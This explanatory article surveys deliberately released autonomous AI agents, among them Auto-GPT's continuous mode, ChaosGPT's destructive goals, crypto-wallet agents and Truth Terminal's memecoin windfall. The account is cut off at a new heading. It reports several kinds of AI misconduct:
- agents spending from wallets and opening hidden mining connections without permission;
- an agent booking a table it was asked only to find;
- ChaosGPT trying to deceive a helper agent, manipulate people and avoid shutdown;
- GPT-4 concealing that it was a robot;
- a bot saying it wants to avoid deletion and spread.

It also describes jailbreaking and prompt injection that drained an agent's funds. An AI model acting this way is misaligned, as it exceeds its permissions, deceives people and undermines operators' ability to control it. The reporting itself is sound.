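# People who deliberately release autonomous AI agents into the world

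## What does it mean to release an AI agent into the world?

In 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with control of a cryptocurrency account, tried to send someone a tip worth $100. It sent tokens worth $450,000 instead, and cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed. A revised version of *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), by the computer scientists Bill Marino and Ari Juels, lists the accident among the mishaps that followed when people began letting AI agents handle money.

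An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools and act on the results. Most people who use agents watch what they do, or at least check the work afterwards. Since 2023, though, some hobbyists, artists and crypto entrepreneurs have deliberately left agents to act among real people, websites and markets with little or no human review. A released agent is one run in this way, and its operator is the person who starts it and who can, at least at first, stop it.

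Releasing an AI agent roughly means letting it act without stopping for a person's approval. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs on tests. A weak agent can therefore run wholly unsupervised, and some early ones did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes autonomy in terms of checkpoints, with a low-autonomy agent pausing often for approval and a high-autonomy one deciding and acting alone. Even after release, the operator has usually written the agent's instructions, pays its bills and may step in now and then, so it is often hard to tell how much of the agent's conduct was its own doing.

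Until recently, releasing an agent took some programming. That changed in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free agent program that people can install on their own computers. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* says that earlier toolkits required users to write code, while OpenClaw users only needed to be able to type a WhatsApp message. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer targeted by one of these agents, wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the underlying software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He wrote that some owners start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has been doing.

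### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called a harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle between the model and the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday, somewhere near the station. The harness puts this goal into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a web browser and a calendar, and sends it to the model. The model may begin with a plan (find restaurants, check for space, book, add it to the calendar). Codex has a tool just for writing down and updating such plans. The model then replies with a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format requesting a search for restaurants near the station. The harness runs the search, adds the results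 to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

Now the prompt contains five restaurants. The model requests the booking page of one, the harness fetches it, and the page shows no free tables on Friday. The model then tries another. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. It ends when the model replies with an ordinary message ("You have a table at 7.30") instead of a tool call, and control returns to the person who asked.

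The growing prompt serves as the agent's short-term memory. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so when the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. An agent needs files to remember anything for longer. OpenClaw uses seven, according to Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, including one for long-term memory and one, the soul document, that tells the agent who it is and how to behave. None of this changes the model itself. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build agents on blockchains, points out that negative feedback goes into the agent's stored notes and doesn't alter the underlying model. If strangers scold an agent, it will behave differently later only if some trace of the scolding is still in its prompt or files.

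The loop normally stops under a few conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two, which are that the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget. Codex has another, because its prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command. An operator who releases an agent is mostly relaxing these conditions.

### What an operator hands over

An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making money or spreading an idea, has no natural stopping point, unlike one asked to book a table. In April 2023, an unnamed user set up ChaosGPT with the open-source program Auto-GPT and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity. The user also switched on "continuous mode", which, The Quint reported, displayed a warning that commands could "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

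Such a goal gives the agent discretion, because the model chooses the intermediate steps and nobody has listed the ones it should avoid. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. They also mention a milder case, in which an agent told to maximize retweets learns that trolling works best. In both cases, the operator left the method open without asking for harm.

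Money also lets an agent run for longer before its budget stops it, and widens the range of things it can do. An agent without money has only free services and whatever its operator has already paid for, while one with money can buy computing time, access to models and human labour. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions RentaHuman, a website through which agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world. Marino and Juels argue that because cryptocurrency is so easy to swap for other resources, access to it should itself count as a dangerous capability, the term safety researchers use for abilities that could let a model do great harm. Agents can also lose cryptocurrency easily. In one of Marino and Juels's examples, an attacker slipped commands to AIxbt, a popular agent with its own funds, and got it to send them about $100,000 worth of ether.

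An agent with a public account can ask strangers for things, argue with them and collect followers. The chatbot Truth Terminal used its X account to obtain $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun used a blog to attack Shambaugh after he turned down its code. Strangers can also influence the agent, because their posts and replies end up in its prompt and the model can mistake them for instructions.

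An agent also needs the means to keep running. The minimum is a timer, because a chatbot sits idle until somebody types. OpenClaw has one that lets the agent act on its own schedule. Next, the agent needs a computer that stays on and credit to pay for the model's replies. Qu and colleagues describe the extreme case, a "self-sovereign agent" that earns enough to pay for its own operation, moves or copies itself between hosts, and adapts as conditions change, all without a human sponsor. They also describe an intermediate stage, in which an agent earns more than it costs but still runs on a single host, so whoever controls that host can shut it down.

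These things matter more in combination. An account can bring in money, money buys running time, and an agent with an open-ended goal always has more to do with that time. ChaosGPT shows how little a goal achieves when the other things are limited. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists its abilities as browsing the web, saving files, running code and talking to other agents. But its account had 19 followers, and its only effect on the world by the time Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* appeared was two tweets. The weakness of 2023 models was surely part of the reason, but model weakness is no longer much of a safeguard.

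### Wallets, memecoins, sealed hardware and open models

A crypto wallet is a cryptocurrency account that a person or a piece of software can control by holding its secret key. Banks want to know who their customers are, which is a problem for software because it has no legal identity. A blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs, checks only that the right key signed the payment. Generally, no bank can freeze the account, no one can reverse a transfer, and the ledger shows an address instead of a name. But exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money often check identities, and the companies behind the main stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar) can freeze those tokens and sometimes do.

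A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token with no use beyond speculation, usually named after a joke. Its price depends on attention, so it suits an agent that can post all day. ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for crypto agents, offers a ready-made agent that issues memecoins and publicizes them. Qu and colleagues find that most of today's partly self-funding agents have a single source of income, typically memecoins, and consider these agents fragile for that reason.

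A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. Most mobile phones have one, for instance to protect face-unlock data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of where the two technologies meet, that a TEE can also give outsiders signed evidence of exactly which program is running inside it. TEEs are attractive for released agents because they can keep a wallet's key out of the operator's reach and prove this to others. However, the TEEs now common in servers protect against hostile software much better than against someone with physical access to the machine. A host can also interrupt the program, or restart it from an earlier saved state so that the agent loses its recent memories.

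An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot switch it off. An agent that relies on a company's model sends that company a request on every turn of its loop, and the company can stop it instantly by banning the account. An agent running on a downloaded model such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen cannot be stopped this way, though someone still has to supply the hardware. Hu and colleagues note that a few hours of extra training can entirely remove an open model's safety guardrails.

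### Deciding for itself and being impossible to switch off

In their survey, Allen and colleagues list as a common misconception the idea that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. Companies that sell wallets for agents often say this, because an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" alone. Allen and colleagues blame part of the confusion on the word "autonomous". AI researchers use it for a system that acts on what it perceives and learns instead of sticking to pre-programmed rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. People who work on blockchains mean that a program resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, which the survey calls execution autonomy.

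A program's ability to make decisions is separate from how hard it is to shut down. A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, may only pay out when a condition holds, yet in most cases even its author cannot change or remove it. A typical AI agent makes many kinds of decisions, but an administrator can stop it by shutting down a server.

A wallet automates an agent's payments, meaning that the agent can make them without a human approving each one, and ordinary financial systems can do that too. It gives the agent neither kind of autonomy, because it makes the agent no smarter and no harder to turn off. Allen and colleagues do grant that blockchain payments have an advantage where censorship is a worry, because the network treats an agent's payment like anybody else's.

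This seems right, but it would be a mistake to conclude that wallets are harmless. Qu and colleagues regard a wallet that nobody can disable as a necessary component of a self-sovereign agent, and that is compatible with the survey's point. If the operator cancels the server, an agent without money has no way to rent another. The survey itself warns elsewhere about "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which nobody can shut down, whether someone deployed them for that purpose or they escaped from a more limited job. (Juels, who co-wrote the warning about crypto and AI agents, is one of the survey's editors.)

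Asking who could still turn an agent off is usually more informative than asking whether it is autonomous. Hu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between autonomous agents, which act without continuous oversight although some higher power may be able to take over, and sovereign agents, which have no higher power above them. Most agents released so far have been autonomous in this sense, but a few builders have tried for something closer to sovereignty.

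### Enthusiasts and their neighbours

The agent's independence is a large part of why people release agents as experiments. Criminals who use language models for phishing, spam and fraud have a different aim. A fraudster wants the victim's money and gains nothing from an agent that does something else.

Companies that sell agent products more closely resemble people who release agents. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, offers developers a toolkit on the grounds that "every AI Agent deserves a wallet", but the customer decides what to build and whether to supervise it. The boundary between the two groups is blurry, since an entrepreneur can release an agent as an experiment and also profit from its memecoin.

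AI laboratories sometimes lose control of agents they meant to keep within limits. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a crypto trading app failed to get the free tokens it needed for testing, so it paid the fees from a funded wallet it had no permission to use, according to Grigera Naón's Fortune article *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real-world value. Marino and Juels describe a similar case at Alibaba, where researchers discovered that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. From the outside, such behaviour could look the same as a released agent's. But these laboratories had set limits that their agents overstepped, whereas the operator of a released agent has chosen to set few or none.

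The table gives the main cases of deliberate release.

| Date | Agent | What the operator handed over |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | ChaosGPT | Five destructive goals, web access, a Twitter account and a mode that ran without pausing |
| June 2024 | Truth Terminal | An account on X and, later, a crypto wallet |
| Late 2024 | Spore.fun | Crypto wallets, memecoins and the means to produce offspring agents |
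| February 2026 | MJ Rathbun | A personality, a coding account and a blog |
| 2026 | Automaton | A crypto wallet and the job of paying for its own running |
| 2026 | Lobstar Wilde | A crypto wallet holding a large sum in tokens |

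## What happened when anyone could first give an agent a goal?

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The next day a designer, Jackson Greathouse Fall, told the model that it was HustleGPT, "an entrepreneurial AI" with $100, and that its only goal was to make as much money as possible from it. Fall would be its "human counterpart" and act for it in the physical world. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, he ruled out manual labour and anything illegal, and promised daily updates for 30 days.

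GPT-4 proposed a website that would earn commissions on environmentally friendly products. It designed the site, drafted a first blog post and wrote prompts for an image generator to make the logo. Fall paid $8.16 for the web address and $29 for hosting, and GPT-4 told him to spend $40 on advertising, so more than three quarters of the budget was allotted on the first day.

The business earned very little. Fall said that investors had put in about $7,800 after four days, but as of March 19 he had made no money except through his Twitter thread, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture. By March 22 he was reporting $130 in revenue, but he had also hired two freelance writers, so it isn't clear that the site made a profit. On April 12 he announced that he would prioritize his other work over HustleGPT, leaving a website with one post and a lot of placeholder text.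 Some of his followers accused him of grifting. His Twitter following had grown from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000 within a few weeks, Fortune (2023) reported.

HustleGPT was barely an agent, because Fall had to carry out GPT-4's suggestions himself. Other people soon tried to do without the human.

### BabyAGI and Auto-GPT

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a whole company alone. He told the story to the journalist Jeremy Kahn for *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). Nakajima built a prototype and tweeted about it, and a friend nicknamed it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. He realized only then that it would work better as a general task-doer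 than as a company founder. He described himself as an investor, not a software developer, and was surprised when programmers began running his code.

BabyAGI was a short program that looped through creating, executing and prioritizing tasks, as Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?*. Suppose someone gives it the goal of opening a bakery. The program takes the first task on its list, such as finding out which permits a bakery needs, and has the model write an answer. It saves the answer in a vector database, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that the program can later look up the ones closest in meaning to its current task. Then it has the model suggest new tasks based on the answer and reprioritize the whole list, and it starts on the top task.

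In Nakajima's original version, all of this happened only in text. The model could write that it had contacted a supplier, but the program had no means of contacting anyone. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, which makes software for linking prompts together, describes BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Other developers, including a team at LangChain, soon built versions that did act on the internet.

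Auto-GPT took actions from the start. Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30. Richards thought that chatbots were powerful but limited because they couldn't refine their own prompts. He wanted to apply GPT-4 to, in his words, "more complex problems that require long-term planning" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Like the other two projects, Auto-GPT was first intended for business. An early description presented it as a program that would develop and manage businesses to increase their owner's net worth.

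An Auto-GPT user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. On each turn, the model produced "thoughts", the reasoning behind them, a plan and a criticism of that plan, followed by a command for the program to run. The project's front page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, advertised internet searches, file storage, and long-term and short-term memory. GPT-4 generated the text, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 summarized files. On the same page, the developers called the program "just an experiment" and doubted that it would do well in complex business situations. They asked users to get in touch if it did.

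Auto-GPT spread very quickly. GitHub users can "star" a project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. On April 2 Auto-GPT had 2,104 stars, 1,509 of them from the previous day, according to Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023). Twitter's recommendation algorithm, which the company had just made public, had more than 39,000. By April 15 Auto-GPT had overtaken it with 67,717 stars, and people had made 9,729 copies of the code to work on, according to Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023). Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* showed about 188,000 stars in late November 2026, so more than a third came in roughly the first 16 days. Stars measure curiosity better than use, but anyone curious needed only a computer and a paid OpenAI account to try Auto-GPT.

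### Continuous mode

By default, Auto-GPT stopped before each command and waited for the user's approval. This could be tedious, since a task with a hundred steps needed a hundred approvals. Users could turn off the approvals by adding "continuous" to the command that started the program.

The documentation for AutoGPT, as the project now spells its name, marks continuous mode with a skull and a warning sign. It describes the mode as "100% automated", "NOT recommended" and "potentially dangerous", and cautions that the agent may run forever and take unauthorized actions. Users can stop the agent by pressing Ctrl+C, but this requires someone at the keyboard, and continuous mode allowed people to leave the agent unattended.

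The developers also disclaimed all liability. Anyone who used Auto-GPT agreed to take sole responsibility for its actions and to cover the developers' legal costs if its use led to a claim against them. The developers acknowledged that the program's actions might be illegal, and left it to users to make sure that they weren't.

Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, took the warning seriously. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (The New Atlantis, 2023), he describes asking Auto-GPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. When its searches failed, the agent rewrote its own code to try another search engine. By his account, it then booked a table using his email address, although he had only asked it to find one. Afterwards he found the passage about continuous mode. Wondering what he had let loose on his computer, he deleted everything he had downloaded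 and restarted the machine.

### ChaosGPT

On April 5, 2023, six days after Auto-GPT appeared, someone else anonymously posted a YouTube video of about 25 minutes titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". It opens with the words "Continuous mode: Enabled" and the same warning, but the user carried on.

The operator had given the agent the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals, each with a short explanation. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) lists them:

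1. Destroy humanity, which the AI regards as a threat to its own survival and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance by accumulating as much power and as many resources as possible.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for its own amusement or as an experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media to brainwash followers.
5. Attain immortality by ensuring its own continued existence, replication and evolution.

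These explanations matter for judging how much of what followed was the agent's own doing. ChaosGPT's hostility to humanity came from its setup, not from reasoning about the world. The setup already included a villain with a motive and a taste for cruelty, and even the idea of using social media, so the model added only the choice of steps.

ChaosGPT's first output was that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Futurism reproduces its plan to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results and work out how to fit the weapons into its long-term planning. Under "criticism", the output listed a need for help from other GPT agents. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961 and the most powerful weapon ever detonated. ChaosGPT then generated a plan to tweet about the bomb to attract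 followers interested in such weapons.

Next, ChaosGPT started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 and instructed it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming, but it still refused. ChaosGPT then went back to searching Google by itself, according to Vice.

The agent posted its two tweets 15 minutes apart. One was a question about what would happen if ChaosGPT obtained a Tsar Bomba. The other called humans among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence and said "we must eliminate them". According to The Decoder, the wording closely follows a plan that the model had just printed on screen, which suggests that the wording came from the model rather than the operator. The plan also specified that any manipulation should stay within the law.

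About a week later, a second video appeared, called "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message". In it, the model reviewed its goals and concluded that destroying humanity would require power and resources "which I currently do not have". It judged global dominance inefficient and chose manipulation, which it could pursue with what it had. It planned to read the comments on its tweets, reply to them, research manipulation techniques and win people over. It also planned to keep its methods legal, which Harrison Dupré described as playing fair in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, and to avoid the attention of authorities who might shut it down.

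ChaosGPT was poor at manipulating people. It tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", which revealed its plan to the people it was trying to manipulate. It told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward under its future rule. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reported that the account had about 2,600 followers and fewer than a hundred likes per tweet. Harrison Dupré later counted about 10,000 followers and found far more mockery than support in the comments.

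ChaosGPT's only effects were a modest number of tweets, a good deal of press, and an audience that had mostly come to watch. According to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, the first video had more than 119,000 views within a week, and the more popular of the first two tweets had almost as many. There is no sign that ChaosGPT obtained a weapon, money or a willing accomplice. It is unclear what happened to the account after its last reported posts, which included "I am here to stay", and the operator has never been publicly identified.

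It's also uncertain how long the agent ran. Continuous mode has no built-in end, so several journalists wrote as though the agent was still running between the videos. A developer asked how anyone could know that, in a thread about *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's community forum. The program was a copy of Auto-GPT on somebody's computer, and when the computer was off "the whole thing stops". The public saw two recordings and some tweets, which would look the same whether the agent had run for a week or for two afternoons.

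Accounts differ on the model too. The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* implies that it was GPT-4, and Futurism introduced the program through Auto-GPT's slogan about making GPT-4 "fully autonomous". The operator's description of the video mentions a modified Auto-GPT and OpenAI's official service but doesn't name a model. The two models would have been easy to confuse, since the standard program used both and ChaosGPT's helper ran on GPT-3.5. The Decoder's statement is the most specific, but it isn't conclusive.

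### Amusement and alarm

A user posted the first video in Auto-GPT's chat community with the comment "This is not funny". Vice's reporter thought it was funny, at least for the time being, and much of the press took a similar tone. The forum developer thought ChaosGPT was closer to a troll bot than to a hacker, because most critical systems have passwords and an AI had no particular advantage in getting past them.

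Inquirer Technology argued that ChaosGPT had no motives of its own and was only following its user's instructions. That is a fair description, but it isn't very reassuring, because the instructions were to destroy humanity. Futurism found the experiment "legitimately worrying", more because of the human motives behind it than because of anything the AI had managed to do.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, agreed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons. But it argued more generally that if somebody one day builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask it to, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Auto-GPT had been public for less than a week when someone gave it a harmful goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise called ChaosGPT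 "merely a warning" because it couldn't make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate danger was that such agents would accidentally run up large bills, though he could easily imagine ones that were hard to control. The investor Nathan Benaich pointed out that agents then depended on expensive calls to OpenAI, but might someday run on free models as capable as GPT-4.

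Nearly everyone agreed that ChaosGPT was harmless because it was incompetent. How reassuring this is depends on why it was incompetent and whether those reasons would last.

### Why the agents of 2023 failed

Memory was one problem. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, and an agent reading web pages reached that limit quickly. Auto-GPT could store older material elsewhere and look it up by similarity of meaning, but that is a poor way to check what the agent has already done. An agent that had lost track of a failed attempt would often propose it again, fail again and continue in the same loop. The Center for AI Safety observed that these agents repeated their own mistakes. In continuous mode, nobody reviewed each step, so the repetition could go unnoticed.

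Errors also built up. In an ordinary chat, the user can correct a wrong answer before asking the next question. Auto-GPT fed the model's output back to the model, so a made-up fact in step three became an assumption in step four. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can never recover from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 50-step task about 8% of the time. To complete the 50-step task 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time. The "criticism" that Auto-GPT requested on every turn should have helped catch mistakes, but it came from the same model that had made them.

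ChaosGPT's goals also gave it almost no feedback. A programming agent can run its code to see whether it works, but ChaosGPT had no way to check whether a Google search about nuclear weapons had brought it any closer to destroying humanity. The best measure of progress it had was its number of followers.

The model also had few tools. The most powerful was running code, because a program can do most things a computer can. But the model would have had to write software that got it something useful, and it lacked the skill to break into other systems and had no money to spend.

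Each step also cost the operator money. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents for about 750 words of prompt and 6 cents for the same amount of reply. The program had to send the model a new prompt on every turn, so a full prompt of 6,000 words cost about 24 cents a turn, or $24 for a hundred turns. O'Dell paid less than 20 cents to run his agent for a couple of hours, so it either took very few steps or relied mostly on GPT-3.5.

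More careful testing had already suggested the same thing. Before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes it as "ineffective" at all three tasks, even though the testers put it in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. The result came from early versions without extra training for them, and the report called for more experiments before anyone drew firm conclusions.

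In one famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it past a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Its private reasoning included a note that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher clicked the links and typed the text. The researcher also nudged the model's reasoning along when it stalled, though press reports treated the episode as an AI hiring a human on its own initiative. The deception in its reasoning was real, but GPT-4, like HustleGPT, needed a person to act for it. Without help, it made things up, and its more complex plans tended to fail partway through.

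### Which of these limits are gone

By 2026, most of the problems that held back early agents are solved. *AI Finds A Way* notes that models can browse the web themselves. They can also take in far more text at once, and condensed prompts and memory files help when that isn't enough. An agent can still forget something important, but it no longer loses track of its task after a few web pages.

Long plans are no longer a reliable obstacle either. Current agents can work through hundreds of steps of a programming job, notice problems and try another approach. This changes the arithmetic above because each step is more likely to succeed and a mistake no longer has to ruin everything after it. Agents can also find and exploit security flaws in real software, so the forum developer's argument that an AI has no edge in breaking into systems is out of date.

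Benaich's free models have also arrived, since some open-weight models are now considerably more capable than GPT-4. Agents can hold money, though that doesn't mean they can earn enough to cover their costs. OpenClaw's timer can get an agent going again without a person having to restart it.

Some of the obstacles that stopped ChaosGPT had little to do with AI. Nuclear weapons are as hard to obtain through Google as they were in 2023, and an agent with a goal like destroying humanity still gets hardly any feedback on its progress. Most agents also still depend on a company's model, which the company can withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its service for developers on October 23, 2026, so an Auto-GPT agent set up to use it that spring would no longer run.

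## How did a bot on social media come to hold millions of dollars?

ChaosGPT attracted an audience but never had any money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, began posting on X (formerly Twitter) in June 2024. Within months its holdings were worth more than a million dollars on paper, mostly because strangers sent it cryptocurrency. Its operator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. According to The Information, his AI experiments were "a quirky passion project" until a famous investor took an interest.

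### The Infinite Backrooms

In early 2024 Ayrey began long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. He was interested in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop the habits its maker trained into it. People often jailbreak models to get forbidden information, such as drug recipes, but Ayrey wanted strange new ideas. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires, for *Slop World*, that he would bring up a subject like consciousness and gently push the model to go deeper.

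This took up Ayrey's evenings, so he automated it by setting two copies of Claude to talk to each other. He had primed one with themes such as self-awareness. The other simulated a computer, which took it out of its usual role as a helpful assistant. He put the conversations on a website and called them the Infinite Backrooms. He announced the site on March 19, according to Know Your Meme.

The two models produced about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey said that in around a third of them, the models arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the models invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene photograph that internet users of the early 2000s tricked each other into opening. Their "Goatse Gospels" taught that contemplating the picture brings spiritual insight. Ayrey thought the idea was likely to catch on and wrote a mock research paper about it.

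### A training mistake

Ayrey then decided to build a copy of himself that could go on talking to Claude forever. He started with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B, according to ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*. He used the base version, which only predicts how a text will continue and hasn't had the extra training that turns a model into a polite assistant. (Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* gives the model as Llama 3.1, but Meta didn't release that until late July 2024, so it could only have been a later replacement.)

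He fine-tuned the model, meaning he continued its training on a smaller collection of text, which included the Backrooms conversations and the mock paper. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew puts this collection at 500 megabytes, or several hundred novels' worth.

Ayrey says he made a coding mistake that skewed the bot's training data. The data was supposed to represent all his conversations with Claude, but it consisted mostly of the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. He had hoped for a curious and reflective version of himself, but got something closer to the teenager who used to annoy people on internet forums, with a fixation on goatse. The bot also wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and that it wanted to get onto other computers, which isn't surprising because a lot of its training text was AIs discussing their own nature.

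Ayrey gave the bot an X account so that it could plead its case to the public. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates this to June 17, 2024. *Slop World* dates it to July, but Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) also says the bot was posting in June. By July 7, the bot was claiming to be sentient and accusing Ayrey of having an affair.

### Marc Andreessen's $50,000

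Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came across Truth Terminal when it had "about 40 followers", Ayrey told the newsletter brainwormsusa. Andreessen found it hilarious and began talking to it in public, and on July 8 and 9 the two negotiated a grant.

The bot asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", according to IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding*. It also asked for a stipend for its creator and announced a plan to launch a crypto token that only people who had interacted with the bot enough could buy. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth $50,000, to an address the bot had posted.

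Somebody then moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. The Daily Dot couldn't tell whether the bot had anything to do with its wallet. Protos argued that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey. The model's jokes seem to have persuaded Andreessen to make the grant, though a person received the bitcoin.

### Who created GOAT?

Truth Terminal kept posting about goatse. It described a new species, "Goatseus Maximus", and vowed to keep writing about it until it existed. On October 10, 2024, an anonymous person created a memecoin with that name, GOAT for short, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token. According to Solana Compass, the person replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to the coin. The bot endorsed it.

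The people involved contradict a story that soon spread, in which an AI had taken a venture capitalist's money and launched its own currency. In a statement reproduced in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT, which he called "a community meme generated around my work". In *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode from their own firm, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) credit "an anonymous developer". Andreessen also said that he had no part in creating the coin and owned none of it.

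Someone else issued the token, and the bot probably couldn't have. On October 21 Ayrey wrote that there was a strong pull towards giving it "the ability to transact on the blockchain", which implies that it didn't yet have this ability. It's easy to see why people thought the bot was responsible, since it had announced in July that it would launch a token.

GOAT's market value, which is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, rose extraordinarily fast:

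| Date | GOAT's market value | Truth Terminal's holdings |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2024 | Over $150 million | |
| October 15 | Over $225 million | |
| The same week | Just under $300 million | Over $500,000 |
| About October 20 | Over $500 million | |
| By October 22 | Over $400 million | 1.93 million GOAT, worth $832,000 |
| November, at its peak | About $1.3 billion | |

The wallet figure for mid-October comes from Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. The bot's GOAT alone was soon worth more than $1 million, and gifts of other coins brought its holdings to millions of dollars. GOAT's price later fell sharply. These values are less reliable than they look because they are calculated as if every token could be sold at the latest price.

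### Posts, prices and more posts

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) calls GOAT a vivid illustration of "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. The bot posts something odd, and a trader issues a coin based on it. Holders tag the bot in their posts, which makes the bot more likely to write about the coin. When it does, the price jumps. Journalists and other traders notice and start following the bot, so its next post reaches more potential buyers.

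Truth Terminal's wallet address was public, so people who had issued a coin could send the bot some and hope for a mention. Scammers and fans created thousands of coins inspired by the bot and tweeted at it constantly. Each gift made it richer on paper, and the prospect that it was about to become the first AI millionaire made a better news story than its crude humour. The most successful of these coins was Fartcoin, which reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. The traders who issued it took the name from a Backrooms conversation in which Truth Terminal was listing ways to raise money.

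Some people used cruder tactics to get the bot to mention a token. It once tweeted about one after someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to limit its conversations about crypto, which somewhat reduced how much it could earn.

Traders can only profit from a memecoin if other people pay more for it than they did. GOAT's first buyers could buy it for almost nothing. Anyone who bought near the peak and held on lost most of their money. Ayrey said on October 21 that he had 1.25 million GOAT, all received as gifts, which would have been worth around $540,000 that week. He hadn't sold any, and said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity.

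On October 29 attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and advertised a fake "Infinite Backrooms" token. They made about $600,000 before its price collapsed, according to Solana Compass. They didn't get into the bot's own account or wallets, but Ayrey's name was enough to find buyers.

### How much did Truth Terminal do by itself?

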